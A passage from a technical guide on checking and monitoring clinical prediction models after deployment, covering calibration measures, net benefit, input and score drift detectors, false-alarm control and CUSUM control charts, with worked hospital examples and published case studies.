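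This bias can mislead a hospital that compares groups of patients. A minority group with 500 patients will usually have a higher ICI than a majority group with 10,000, even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

Many older studies report the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead of an interval. The test divides patients into groups, adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected events, each scaled by the chance variation for its group, and gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is perfectly calibrated. For the 1,000 patients the total is 69, far above 7.8, the threshold for failing the test with three groups. With only 100 patients in the same proportions (60, 30 and 10 patients, with 6, 6 and 3 events), the total is 6.9, so the same poorly calibrated model passes.

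In very large samples, however, a model can fail the test because of a trivial error. If 100,000 patients all had a predicted risk of 5% and 5.2% had the event, the model would fail, although the error would make no difference to anyone's care. The p-value also doesn't show the size or direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test in both papers.

### Strong calibration and subgroups

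Strong calibration means that the predicted risk is right for every combination of the model's inputs, such as 71-year-olds two days after bowel surgery with a pulse of 112 and a breathing rate of 24. No hospital can check this, because even ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, which would leave on average fewer than five of the silent trial's 5,000 patients in each. Van Calster and colleagues call this level of calibration utopian.

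A hospital can draw separate curves for a few important groups, which is worthwhile because errors in opposite directions cancel out when the groups are combined. Suppose the model gives 500 medical patients and 500 surgical patients a risk of 10% each, and 30 of the medical patients and 70 of the surgical patients have the event. The overall O:E ratio is 100/100, or 1, and the overall curve goes through the diagonal at 10%. But the ratio is 0.6 for medical patients and 1.4 for surgical patients, so alarms go off too easily for medical patients and not easily enough for surgical patients.

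*Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* tested two British scores for the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and a version of the American Framingham equation, by following people of European, South Asian and African Caribbean origin in London for 10 years. Framingham overestimated risk in African Caribbeans, and both scores underestimated it in South Asian women. Some groups were small (307 African Caribbean men, for example), so the size of these errors is uncertain.

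### From risks to decisions

A model can be calibrated but still useless. If it predicted a 15% risk for all 1,000 patients in the table, the O:E ratio would be 1, the ECE would be 0 and the calibration curve would be a single point on the diagonal. But the AUROC would be 0.5, and every patient would get the same decision at any threshold.

To find out whether a model improves decisions, an analyst has to take account of what each kind of mistake costs. Net benefit does this by using the decision threshold, t:

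Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of patients. A threshold t of 10% implies that acting on 10 patients to help one is just worthwhile, so the benefit of one true positive equals the harm of nine false positives. The weight t/(1 − t) is therefore 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.

ADNEX helps decide whether a woman should have advanced surgery for cancer or a more conservative operation, and 10% is a commonly recommended risk threshold for that decision. Among 894 women, the model flagged 414 with a malignant tumor and 164 with a benign one at that threshold. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020, or 0.44.

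This net benefit means little until it is compared with that of treating nobody, which is always 0, and that of treating everybody. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9, or 0.43, so the model's advantage is only about 0.014. The model would have spared 296 women with benign tumors an unnecessary operation, but 20 women with cancer would have had too conservative an operation. At nine to one, sparing the 296 counts as much as giving about 33 women with cancer the right operation, so the net gain is equivalent to 13 more women with cancer treated correctly among the 894.

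The example hospital can do the same with its 1,000 admissions. At a threshold of 10%, the model produced 30 true positives and 90 false positives, so its net benefit is 0.03 − 0.09/9, or 0.02. Responding to every patient as if they were deteriorating would score −0.06, and responding to none would score 0. The model is therefore better than either default, provided that the harm of a false alert is no more than a ninth of the benefit of a true one. If the hospital chose the 10% threshold because it produced as many alerts as the nurses could handle, the one-ninth weight doesn't reflect that trade-off, and the hospital should work out a separate weight with its clinicians.

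People disagree about the right threshold, so analysts usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. Clinicians from several countries put the range for ADNEX at 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than both defaults throughout.

Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit should have a confidence interval. Van Calster and colleagues exempt it from their general advice to report intervals, because some decision theorists hold that one should simply choose the option with the highest expected benefit. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley calculate the uncertainty in the difference in net benefit between the model and the better default. A hospital using net benefit as evidence of safety should probably report an interval for that difference, since an advantage of 0.014 could easily be smaller in the next 894 women.

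### Similar AUROCs, twice as many patients

QRISK2 and Framingham show how much a calibration error can matter when the treatment threshold is fixed. *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) compared them using the records of two million patients at 364 general practices. It used the version of Framingham that NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, had recommended until 2010. Doctors offered preventive treatment to people with a risk of 20% or more.

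Among men aged 35 to 74, QRISK2 and Framingham discriminated similarly well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.750. But Framingham overestimated men's risk by about 5 percentage points. Of every 1,000 men, QRISK2 put 110 at or above the 20% risk threshold, and Framingham put 206. (The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues gives Framingham's AUROC as 0.776, which is the figure for women.)

Some of the extra 96 men did go on to have cardiovascular events. Collins and Altman count 54 events per 1,000 men during follow-up, of which QRISK2 identified 18 and Framingham 27. QRISK2 would also have identified 27 with its threshold lowered to 15%, and it would have selected 191 men, slightly fewer than Framingham. The two scores ranked men in similar ways. Most of the difference arose because Framingham gave higher risks, so doctors using it were in effect treating at a lower threshold than they thought.

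Whether those additional patients should have had treatment depends on their real risk, which Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues measured in *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*. Patients whose predicted risk was above 20% on Framingham but below 20% on QRISK2 had an observed 10-year risk of 16.6%. Those above 20% only on QRISK2 had an observed risk of 23.3%. By the official threshold, QRISK2 classified both groups correctly. The researchers who reported these figures also developed QRISK2, but the independent comparison by Collins and Altman also favoured it. At the 20% threshold, QRISK2 had a higher net benefit in men, equivalent to identifying five more cases per 1,000 with no more unnecessary treatment.

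*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes the successor to QRISK2. A later evaluation of QRISK2, *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, found the score well calibrated in both sexes, but 99% of men aged 60 or over had a predicted risk of at least 10%. A 10% threshold would therefore lead to the same decision for nearly every man in that age group, however accurate the individual predictions were.

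### Errors near the threshold and far from it

A calibration error changes a decision only if it puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold, so the invented model with a slope of 0.42 can be harmless or harmful depending on where the threshold is.

| Threshold | Net benefit of model | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.017 | −0.417 | 0 |

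At a treatment threshold of 7%, the model is worse than treating everybody because it leaves out 600 patients whose real risk is 10%. At 40%, it is worse than treating nobody because it selects 100 patients whose real risk is only 30%. At 15%, all three groups are on the correct side of the threshold, so correcting the risks would not change any decision. The AUROC is 0.63 in every row.

Mishra and colleagues prove a general version of this. Among all the ways of rescaling a score that keep patients in the same order, net benefit at a threshold is highest if and only if the rescaled score is calibrated at that threshold.

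A calibration error can be harmless if it doesn't change a patient's risk group. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model for people with iron deficiency anemia. The model was well calibrated up to a predicted risk of about 17%, but patients with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of around 20%. Everyone above 17.5% belonged to the "very high risk" group, so the error did not change their group. It would have mattered if doctors had told patients the number. Couples deciding about fertility treatment, for example, may rely on the predicted chance of a birth itself, so a model used for that purpose needs to be well calibrated across the whole range of predictions.

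Even an error at the threshold can change many decisions while having little effect on net benefit. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's risks to fit the 894 women, its net benefit at a 10% threshold barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444, but its sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and its specificity fell from 64% to 42%. The corrected model would flag about 13 more women with cancer and about 105 more with benign tumors. That ratio is close to nine to one, the point at which benefit and harm balance at a 10% threshold. Net benefit changes little when patients near the threshold cross it, because the benefit and harm of flagging them are almost equal. But surgeons would perform about 120 more advanced operations.

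The example hospital should therefore check calibration most closely at scores around 10%. It can add two calibration limits to its written plan. Over three months, the O:E ratio must stay between 0.80 and 1.25, and among scores from 8% to 12%, the observed rate must stay between 7% and 14%. With about 150 deteriorations a quarter, a perfectly calibrated model would fall outside the O:E limits by chance less than 1% of the time. But once the alerts are live, a ratio below 1 may also mean that nurses are acting on them and preventing deteriorations.

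## Watching inputs and scores before outcomes are known

The calibration limits in the example hospital's plan depend on about 150 deteriorations, so the hospital needs three months of outcomes for each check, but the model's inputs and scores are available the same day. If the laboratory feed breaks on a Monday, the hospital can find out on Tuesday, long before enough patients have deteriorated to reveal a fall in sensitivity.

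Labels for many models take longer to arrive. A model that predicts hospital admission over the next year has to be checked against outcomes a year later. For a model that reads images, there is no label until a radiologist checks the scan, and most departments can check only a sample. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates such delays for a model that predicts whether people seek mental-health treatment. The model's positive predictive value fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An outcome-based monitor raised an alarm soon after the fall began when labels arrived immediately, somewhat later when they took a week, and never when they took a month. The missed alarm was almost inevitable because the simulation covered only about 33 days, but a real hospital with the same delay would also have used the worse model for at least a month without knowing.

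### Three kinds of drift

Let X be a patient's inputs and Y the outcome, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the data before and after launch. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of drift by what changes and what stays the same between P₀ and P₁.

- Covariate shift: P₀(X) ≠ P₁(X), but P₀(Y | X) = P₁(Y | X). The patients differ, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk as before. An example is a model that developers trained on elderly patients and a hospital uses for younger ones.
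- Label shift: P₀(Y) ≠ P₁(Y), but P₀(X | Y) = P₁(X | Y). The outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. This can happen in an outbreak.
- Concept drift: P₀(Y | X) ≠ P₁(Y | X), but P₀(X) = P₁(X). Patients look the same, but their inputs now imply a different outcome. For example, a new guideline may change the diagnosis that doctors give for the same findings.

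Real changes often combine these types of shift. Dolin and colleagues class a new troponin test as covariate shift, because the laboratory's numbers change. But if a result of 40 on the new test does not mean what 40 meant on the old one, the link between input and outcome has changed too.

Pure covariate shift can harm a real model's predictions because no real model gives the right risk for every kind of patient. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model of missed appointments. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of these predictions and had an unusual mix of services. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%.

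### Missing, impossible and outdated values

The simplest checks count values that are missing or outside a plausible range. If a new laboratory system starts reporting lactate in milligrams per deciliter instead of millimoles per liter, every value becomes nine times as large, and a range check will detect the problem on the first morning. Guan and colleagues call such sudden faults "hard failures" and gradual drift a "soft failure". A single absurd value can produce a confident but wrong prediction, so a hospital should run these checks before the model calculates each score as well as in a daily summary.

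Values can also be plausible but out of date. BEACON, the intensive-care model in Bern, gave patients who were about to deteriorate much lower risk scores when their latest lactate result was old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that staff were worried, although some patients without a recent test may also have looked healthier on other measures.

A range check would have passed all of those lactate values. A drift detector would probably have missed the fault too, because it detects change and BEACON seems to have had this weakness from the start. The example hospital should therefore record the age of each input, compare scores based on fresh results with scores based on old ones during the silent trial, and mark or withhold scores based on results older than a set limit.

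### Comparing one input with its past

To find subtler changes, a hospital can compare an input's whole distribution with its distribution in the silent trial. Suppose the wards replace nurses' counts of breathing rate with automatic monitors that read slightly higher. The hospital divides the silent-trial patients into four equal bands by their first breathing rate, then sorts this month's patients into the same bands.

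| Breaths per minute | Silent trial (5,000 patients) | This month (1,000 patients) | Gap in cumulative share | Term in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 25% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| 16 to 17 | 25% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| 18 to 20 | 25% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Over 20 | 25% | 35% | 0 | 0.034 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the silent trial, 50% of patients had a rate below 18, compared with 35% this month, so the gap is 0.15. The test raises an alarm because this gap is above 1.36 × √(1/5,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.047, which would happen less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

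The population stability index (PSI) adds up a term for each band:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

where p is the band's old share and q its new share. Here the total is 0.105. A common threshold for an alarm is 0.2, so on the same data the PSI raises none.

The results differ because the KS test checks whether a change is larger than chance would produce, while the PSI measures how large it is. With 100,000 patients in each period, the KS test would raise an alarm for a gap of 0.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to affect anyone's care.

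The PSI, by contrast, can raise false alarms when samples are small. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, its average value is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new patients. With ten bands and 50 patients, that is 0.18, almost at the threshold. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran detectors for 30 simulated days on census data without any drift. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The example hospital admits about 33 patients a day, so it should pool at least a week of admissions before calculating the index.

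It should also use one reading per patient, because these tests assume independent observations and hourly readings from the same patient are not independent.

### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model that predicts patients' risk of hospitalization over the next year from 48 inputs. Nurses use the predictions to decide whom to follow up first. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one input, the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases. The cause was a new test kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March. The input's distribution kept changing for 18 months, presumably because each patient's old result stayed in the record until the next test.

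Clalit's team tested whether the shift mattered by running the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk would have changed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The effect was small because the model gives LDH little weight. A similar shift in a heavily weighted input could have changed which patients nurses called first.

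Clalit's check is a good model for other hospitals because it turns a statistical alarm into a count of affected patients without waiting a year for outcomes. But the laboratory had known about the new kit since March, so a rule requiring the laboratory to announce such changes, like the review trigger in the example hospital's plan, would have been quicker than any detector.

A shift in the inputs can also be temporary. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports that lactate and albumin values differed significantly from the training data in 2021, during the pandemic, but not in 2023. A hospital that had rebuilt its model around the 2021 data might have had to rebuild it again.

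### Comparing many inputs at once

Checking inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose a software fault attaches blood pressures to the wrong patients. Pulse and blood pressure each keep the same distribution, but the combinations become meaningless.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patients. An analyst first chooses a similarity function, k, that is 1 for two identical patients and close to 0 for two very different ones. Then

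MMD² = (average k among old patients) + (average k among new patients) − 2 × (average k between old and new patients)

The detector adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new patients. If the two groups come from the same distribution, patients are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to 0. If the averages are 0.40 and 0.42 within the groups and 0.35 between them, the result is 0.40 + 0.42 − 0.70, or 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, the analyst shuffles the patients between the two groups many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, the detector raises an alarm.

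The result depends heavily on k. Singh shifted age, one of 14 variables, by up to 20 years. MMD with default settings detected almost none of these shifts, while the KS test detected the strongest shifts on up to 90% of days. Dolin and colleagues also warn that tests on many variables need larger samples.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the output of a prediction model instead of its raw inputs. This reduces the number of variables and makes the detector less sensitive to changes that hardly affect the predictions. They tested it on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks.

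The detector found no shift when two of the hospitals changed to a more sensitive troponin test, but it found shifts at another hospital when the number of tests for D-dimer (a marker of clotting) and BNP (a marker of heart failure) changed. After these shifts, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 in patients with respiratory disease. As in Bern, the model was sensitive to which tests doctors ordered as well as to the results.

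The length of the comparison period also mattered. The detector found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020 when the researchers used a rolling 14-day window.

### Controlling false alarms

If the example hospital tests each of its model's 30 inputs every day at the 5% level, it should expect 1.5 false alarms a day even without drift. If the inputs were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With false alarms this frequent, staff would soon stop looking at the alerts.

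The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so an input is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. This reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 5% a day, which still means false alarms on one or two days a month, and it makes real shifts harder to detect.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/30, the second with 0.05 × 2/30, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and that input and all those before it get an alarm. If the smallest five p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.04, the limits are 0.0017, 0.0033, 0.0050, 0.0067 and 0.0083, so the first four inputs get an alarm.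 Only the first would get one with Bonferroni.

Both methods cover one day's tests. For ongoing monitoring, Dolin and colleagues recommend "online" procedures, such as SAFFRON, that control the false discovery rate across a continuing stream of tests.

Singh's experiment is weak evidence on how well corrections work, and the arithmetic above is a better guide. The paper's text describes a large reduction in false alarms, but its detailed tables give identical counts with and without the correction. The paper also uses a corrected significance level of 0.007, when the correct level for 14 variables is about 0.0036.

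A hospital would also get far fewer false alarms from weekly tests of five or six inputs that strongly affect the score than from daily tests of 30 inputs. Checks for missing and impossible values take little effort, so they can still cover every input.

### Watching the scores

The example hospital's plan already includes one check on scores that needs no outcome data. The hospital must act if alerts exceed 16% of admissions. However, the alert rate alone does not show whether patients are sicker or the model is faulty.

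Scores can still reveal practical problems. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission to intensive care, when doctors were already at the bedside. Alarms in that hour were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later had organ failure. The hospital stopped sending doctors alarms from that first hour.

Hospital groups should monitor each site separately. If the mean predicted risk doubles from 5% to 10% at one of ten equally large hospitals, the group's mean rises only to 5.5%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) therefore proposes a separate monitor for each site and tests the idea in a simulation with real breast images.

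Another option is to compare a model's output with that of other models. Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model does this for software that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. Five other models trained for the same task analyze every scan, and the radiologist sees how many agree with the main one. The method doesn't require access to the commercial product's internal workings. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the method on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared product.

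| | Product correct | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning. But all five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter. Most of these scans had very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. Models trained for the same task on similar images tend to make errors on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

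The value of the warnings also depends on how common bleeds are. The researchers estimated how much accuracy could improve if radiologists corrected the errors that the system flagged. Where 5% of patients had a bleed, warnings on positive results could raise accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Warnings on negative results had a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and could raise accuracy by only 0.4%, because the product was already right about 98% of the time. An outpatient clinic might therefore want warnings only on positive results.

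Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that each new use needs its own labeled training data and that performance differed by gender, age and race. The monitoring system therefore needs its own subgroup checks.

### Do alarms predict worse performance?

A large shift in the inputs can be harmless. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that detects tumors in microscope images. They compared a reference set of images from three hospitals with images from two others that used different scanners. For both of these hospitals, the distance from the reference set, measured by MMD, was about 25 times the normal variation within that set. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other.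 By another measure of distance, the shift was twice as large at the hospital where AUROC rose.

The model's confidence was a better guide to performance. At the hospital where performance fell, its predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, and an indicator based on this loss of confidence tracked the fall closely. The result is promising, but it comes from comparing two hospitals, and the indicator would miss a fall in performance if the model made its errors with high confidence.

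*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a detector designed to ignore harmless shifts. It creates many slightly different versions of a model and measures how often each disagrees with the original on new patients. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is unusually high compared with the rates on the original data.

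The researchers first compared eight detectors on data where models were known to perform worse. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, the detectors caught 9% to 38% of the failures with samples of 10 patients, and 27% to 98% with samples of 50. No detector was best everywhere. The one that caught 98% on the heart records caught 59% on microscope images at the same sample size. D3M caught 69% on the heart records, but its results varied widely between runs.

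They then used hospital records to test a model that predicts death within 14 days. Its developers had trained it on data from before 2018. The data changed over the following years, but the model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other detectors. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older ones, performance fell clearly and all the detectors flagged the shift. Large, harmful shifts seem fairly easy to detect, but avoiding alarms about harmless ones is harder.

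Much of this evidence comes from simulations or old data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* tested detectors on retinal images and recommends trying them on real shifts encountered by a deployed system before relying on them. Until a hospital has done this, it should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the model has become worse.

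### When the inputs look normal

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a model still performs well. In the mental-health simulation, none of the label-free monitors reliably detected the fall in the model's positive predictive value. At Mount Sinai, patients missed more appointments during storms and heat waves, and the attendance model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084, even though the patients and their bookings probably looked much as they did on other days.

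In Dolin and colleagues' framework, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerated amount, and then looks for the patients most affected. The first stage includes a test for concept drift, which needs labels because it compares the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y), before and after launch. A hospital that runs only the label-free tests in the first stage could therefore miss concept drift and never reach the second stage, so it should test performance on schedule even when those tests detect no change.

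Hospitals can shorten the wait by using an earlier outcome as a substitute for the final one. For a model that predicts readmission within 90 days, for example, a hospital could start with readmissions within 30 days. Dolin and colleagues caution that such substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time.

Suppose the example hospital opens a step-down unit for patients who need close monitoring but not intensive care. Before it opened, 40 of the 50 deteriorations a month were ICU transfers and 10 were deaths on the ward. Half of those 40 patients now go to the new unit instead, and a transfer there does not count as an event, so the monthly total falls to 30. Ward patients' pulses, breathing rates and laboratory results have not changed, so the model gives the same scores. If it was well calibrated, its O:E ratio drops from 1 to 0.6, below the limit of 0.80. None of the input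 or score detectors would flag the change, and the predictions of five other models trained on last year's records would probably all match the model's own.

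## Tracking performance once outcomes are known

Comparing outcomes with predictions reveals the effect of the step-down unit. After one month, the shortfall of 20 deteriorations is just within the range expected by chance. After two months, the shortfall is well outside that range, so a hospital that charts the comparison monthly would find the problem before its quarterly review.

A control chart plots a measure over time and triggers an alarm when the measure crosses set limits. Feng and colleagues recommend control charts for clinical models because the charts help to separate ordinary ups and downs ("common-cause variation") from a change that needs an explanation ("special-cause variation").

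### Adding up the excess

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients a month and gives each a 10% risk, so it predicts 100 events a month. Then the true rate rises to 12%.

A Shewhart chart tests each month's count separately. If the model were right, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9.5. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the expected count, which is 128.5 here. With a true rate of 12%, a typical month has 120 events, which is below the limit. Only about one month in five would exceed it, so the average wait for an alarm is five months.

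A CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") is quicker because it carries the excess forward. The simplest version plots

C = Σ(O − E)

where O is the number of events in a month, E is the sum of that month's predicted risks, and the sum runs over all months so far. The limit is

L = 3 × √Σp(1 − p)

where the sum runs over all patients so far and p is each patient's predicted risk. In the example, C is expected to grow by 20 a month. L grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of patients, so C eventually overtakes it. The table also shows a unit with 100 patients a month.

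| Month | Expected excess, 1,000 a month | Limit | Expected excess, 100 a month | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28.5 | 2 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40.2 | 4 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 49.3 | 6 | 15.6 |
| 12 | 240 | 98.6 | 24 | 31.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 127.3 | 40 | 40.2 |
| 21 | 420 | 130.4 | 42 | 41.2 |

The larger unit's excess is expected to pass the limit in month 3, and the smaller unit's in month 21. Both need the same number of patients, about 2,025, and the smaller unit takes ten times as long to see them. In general, the expected excess passes the limit after

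N = 9 × p(1 − p)/d²

patients, where d is the gap between the true rate and the predicted one. Because d is squared, the size of the error matters a great deal. If the true rate were 11%, the chart would need 8,100 patients. If it were 20%, it would need 81.

These are expected values, and the total on a real chart may rise faster or more slowly. With 1,000 patients a month, the total has about a 72% chance of being above the limit at the end of month 3 and a 98% chance at the end of month 6. If the model is right, the chance of a false alarm is between 0.1% and 0.2% at any one monthly check, and at most about 2% over a year. A second limit below zero, which the hospital needs to catch overestimated risks, roughly doubles these chances.

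### Restarting the sum

The longer the simple chart runs, the more slowly it detects a change, because its limit keeps widening. If the model is well calibrated for two years before the true rate rises to 12%, the excess is expected to pass the limit in the ninth month after the change instead of the third.

The standard CUSUM avoids this by going back to zero whenever the recent past looks normal:

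S = max(0, previous S + O − E − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift that the hospital wants to detect. Here the shift is 20, so k is 10. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a fixed limit, h. Suppose h is 20 and five months have 104, 97, 121, 118 and 126 events. S is 0 in the first two months because neither count exceeds 110. It then rises to 11, 19 and 35, so the alarm sounds in the fifth month.

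With these settings, a rise in the true rate to 12% takes just under three months to detect on average, and a well-calibrated model would cause a false alarm less than once in 20 years. Halving h to 10 cuts the average delay to just under two months but causes a false alarm about every three years. Every control chart involves this trade-off, and the hospital should choose the balance before launch, along with its other limits. For a deterioration model, a warning one month earlier seems worth one needless investigation every three years.

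Published detection delays can look much shorter. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure, with one new patient at each time point, and the chart raised an alarm only five patients after the change. Blood pressure is a numerical outcome known within minutes, so each patient's reading gives the size of the forecast error. A yes-or-no event with a 10% risk provides much less information per patient.

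Seasonal patterns can also trigger alarms. If more patients deteriorate every winter for reasons the model does not capture, the chart will cross its limit every winter. Feng and colleagues suggest including known seasonal patterns in the expected values and charting only the remaining variation.

### Small units and subgroups

A chart with no alarms is good evidence only in a large unit. In the unit with 100 patients a month, if the true rate were a fifth higher than predicted for a whole year, the total would have only about a one in four chance of being above its limit in month 12. A Shewhart chart would do even worse, taking more than five years on average to raise an alarm. The restarting CUSUM, set for similarly rare false alarms, would take roughly 15 months.

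A small unit can tighten its limit from three standard deviations to two. The expected excess then passes the limit in month 10, but each monthly check has a 2% to 3% chance of a false alarm. The unit can also pool its data with similar units that use the same model, but this can hide a problem that only one of them has. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which concerns hospital patients with COVID-19, describes a related dilemma over how much recent data to use. Short windows follow changes closely but may contain too few patients. The paper uses the latest 2,000 patients, a number the small unit would take 20 months to reach.

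Subgroups, like small units, have few outcomes, so a chart takes longer to detect a problem in them. In the example hospital, which has 50 deteriorations a month, a chart would detect a 20% excess in about five months. Patients aged 80 and over have about 10 deteriorations a month, so detecting the same relative excess in that group would take nearly two years. Many hospitals would not see it even then, because they have no separate chart for the group. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical risk models over ten years, describes current practice as monitoring and updating a single model for the whole population.

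Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM to monitor BEACON, the intensive-care model in Bern, tracking the difference in AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. In early February 2026, the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.311. The CUSUM rose to 0.231, just over its warning limit of 0.225, and then fell back. They attributed the alarm to small numbers.

That explanation is plausible because the pilot included 64 women over 114 days, or about ten per period. If five of those ten developed circulatory failure, an AUROC of 0.81 would have a standard error of about 0.15, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3. But AUROC over the whole pilot was still lower for women (0.81) than for men (0.87). The brief alarm is weak evidence of a sudden change, and its disappearance does equally little to show that the model works as well for women as for men.

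Monitoring can detect a large error even in a tiny group. Only 2,122 of the Mount Sinai attendance model's predictions were for evening appointments, but patients missed 58.5% of these appointments when the model had predicted 31.7%, a difference of about 570 appointments. By the formula above, a chart of evening appointments alone would be expected to cross its limit after about 27 appointments, or within a few days.

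The model overestimated missed appointments by 5 to 13 percentage points in the morning, in the afternoon and at night. Those appointments far outnumbered the evening ones, so a single chart for all appointments would have shown overestimation. A team that responded by lowering every prediction would have made the evening predictions worse. The evening results probably differed because of the unusual mix of services, since women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments and 5.9% of the rest.

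Noori and colleagues found another error by comparing appointments that staff had changed after booking with those they had not. The model's predictions were 10.2 points higher for changed appointments, but the observed rate was only 3.8 points higher. The model's overall AUROC of 0.646 does not reveal either problem. Hospitals should therefore define subgroups by how the service runs (time of day, clinic, type of booking) as well as by age and sex.

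### Calibration can drift while AUROC holds

AUROC is a poor measure to chart on its own because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. If a new treatment halves every patient's odds of an event, every prediction becomes too high, but the AUROC barely changes.

The best-known early evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven types of model for predicting hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their discrimination, but their calibration got worse. The kidney-injury models, built on admissions from 2003, increasingly overestimated risk over the next nine years. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models.

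A later simulation, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, isolates one cause, a steady rise or fall in the event rate while the model stays the same. At the end, the C-index (the equivalent of AUROC for survival models) was 0.81 whether or not the researchers had updated the model. The calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of its target of 1. Only the calibration intercept showed the problem, moving further from 0 at each check.

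More recently, *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after launch. Calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination, and AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. Missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available often preceded the loss of calibration, and were more closely associated with it than changes in the patients were. This is a good reason to keep the simple daily checks on inputs, although the association cannot prove that the data faults caused the drift.

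The CUSUM of excess events has a blind spot of its own. It follows only mean calibration, so it misses errors that cancel out in the total. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, describe a detector that follows the whole calibration curve instead. It works in three steps:

1. After each new outcome, the detector adjusts the calibration curve slightly toward that outcome.
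2. It reads off the gap between the patient's predicted risk and the curve, and adds this gap to a window of recent gaps.
3. It compares the older and newer parts of the window. If the newer gaps are clearly larger, it raises an alarm and drops the older part.

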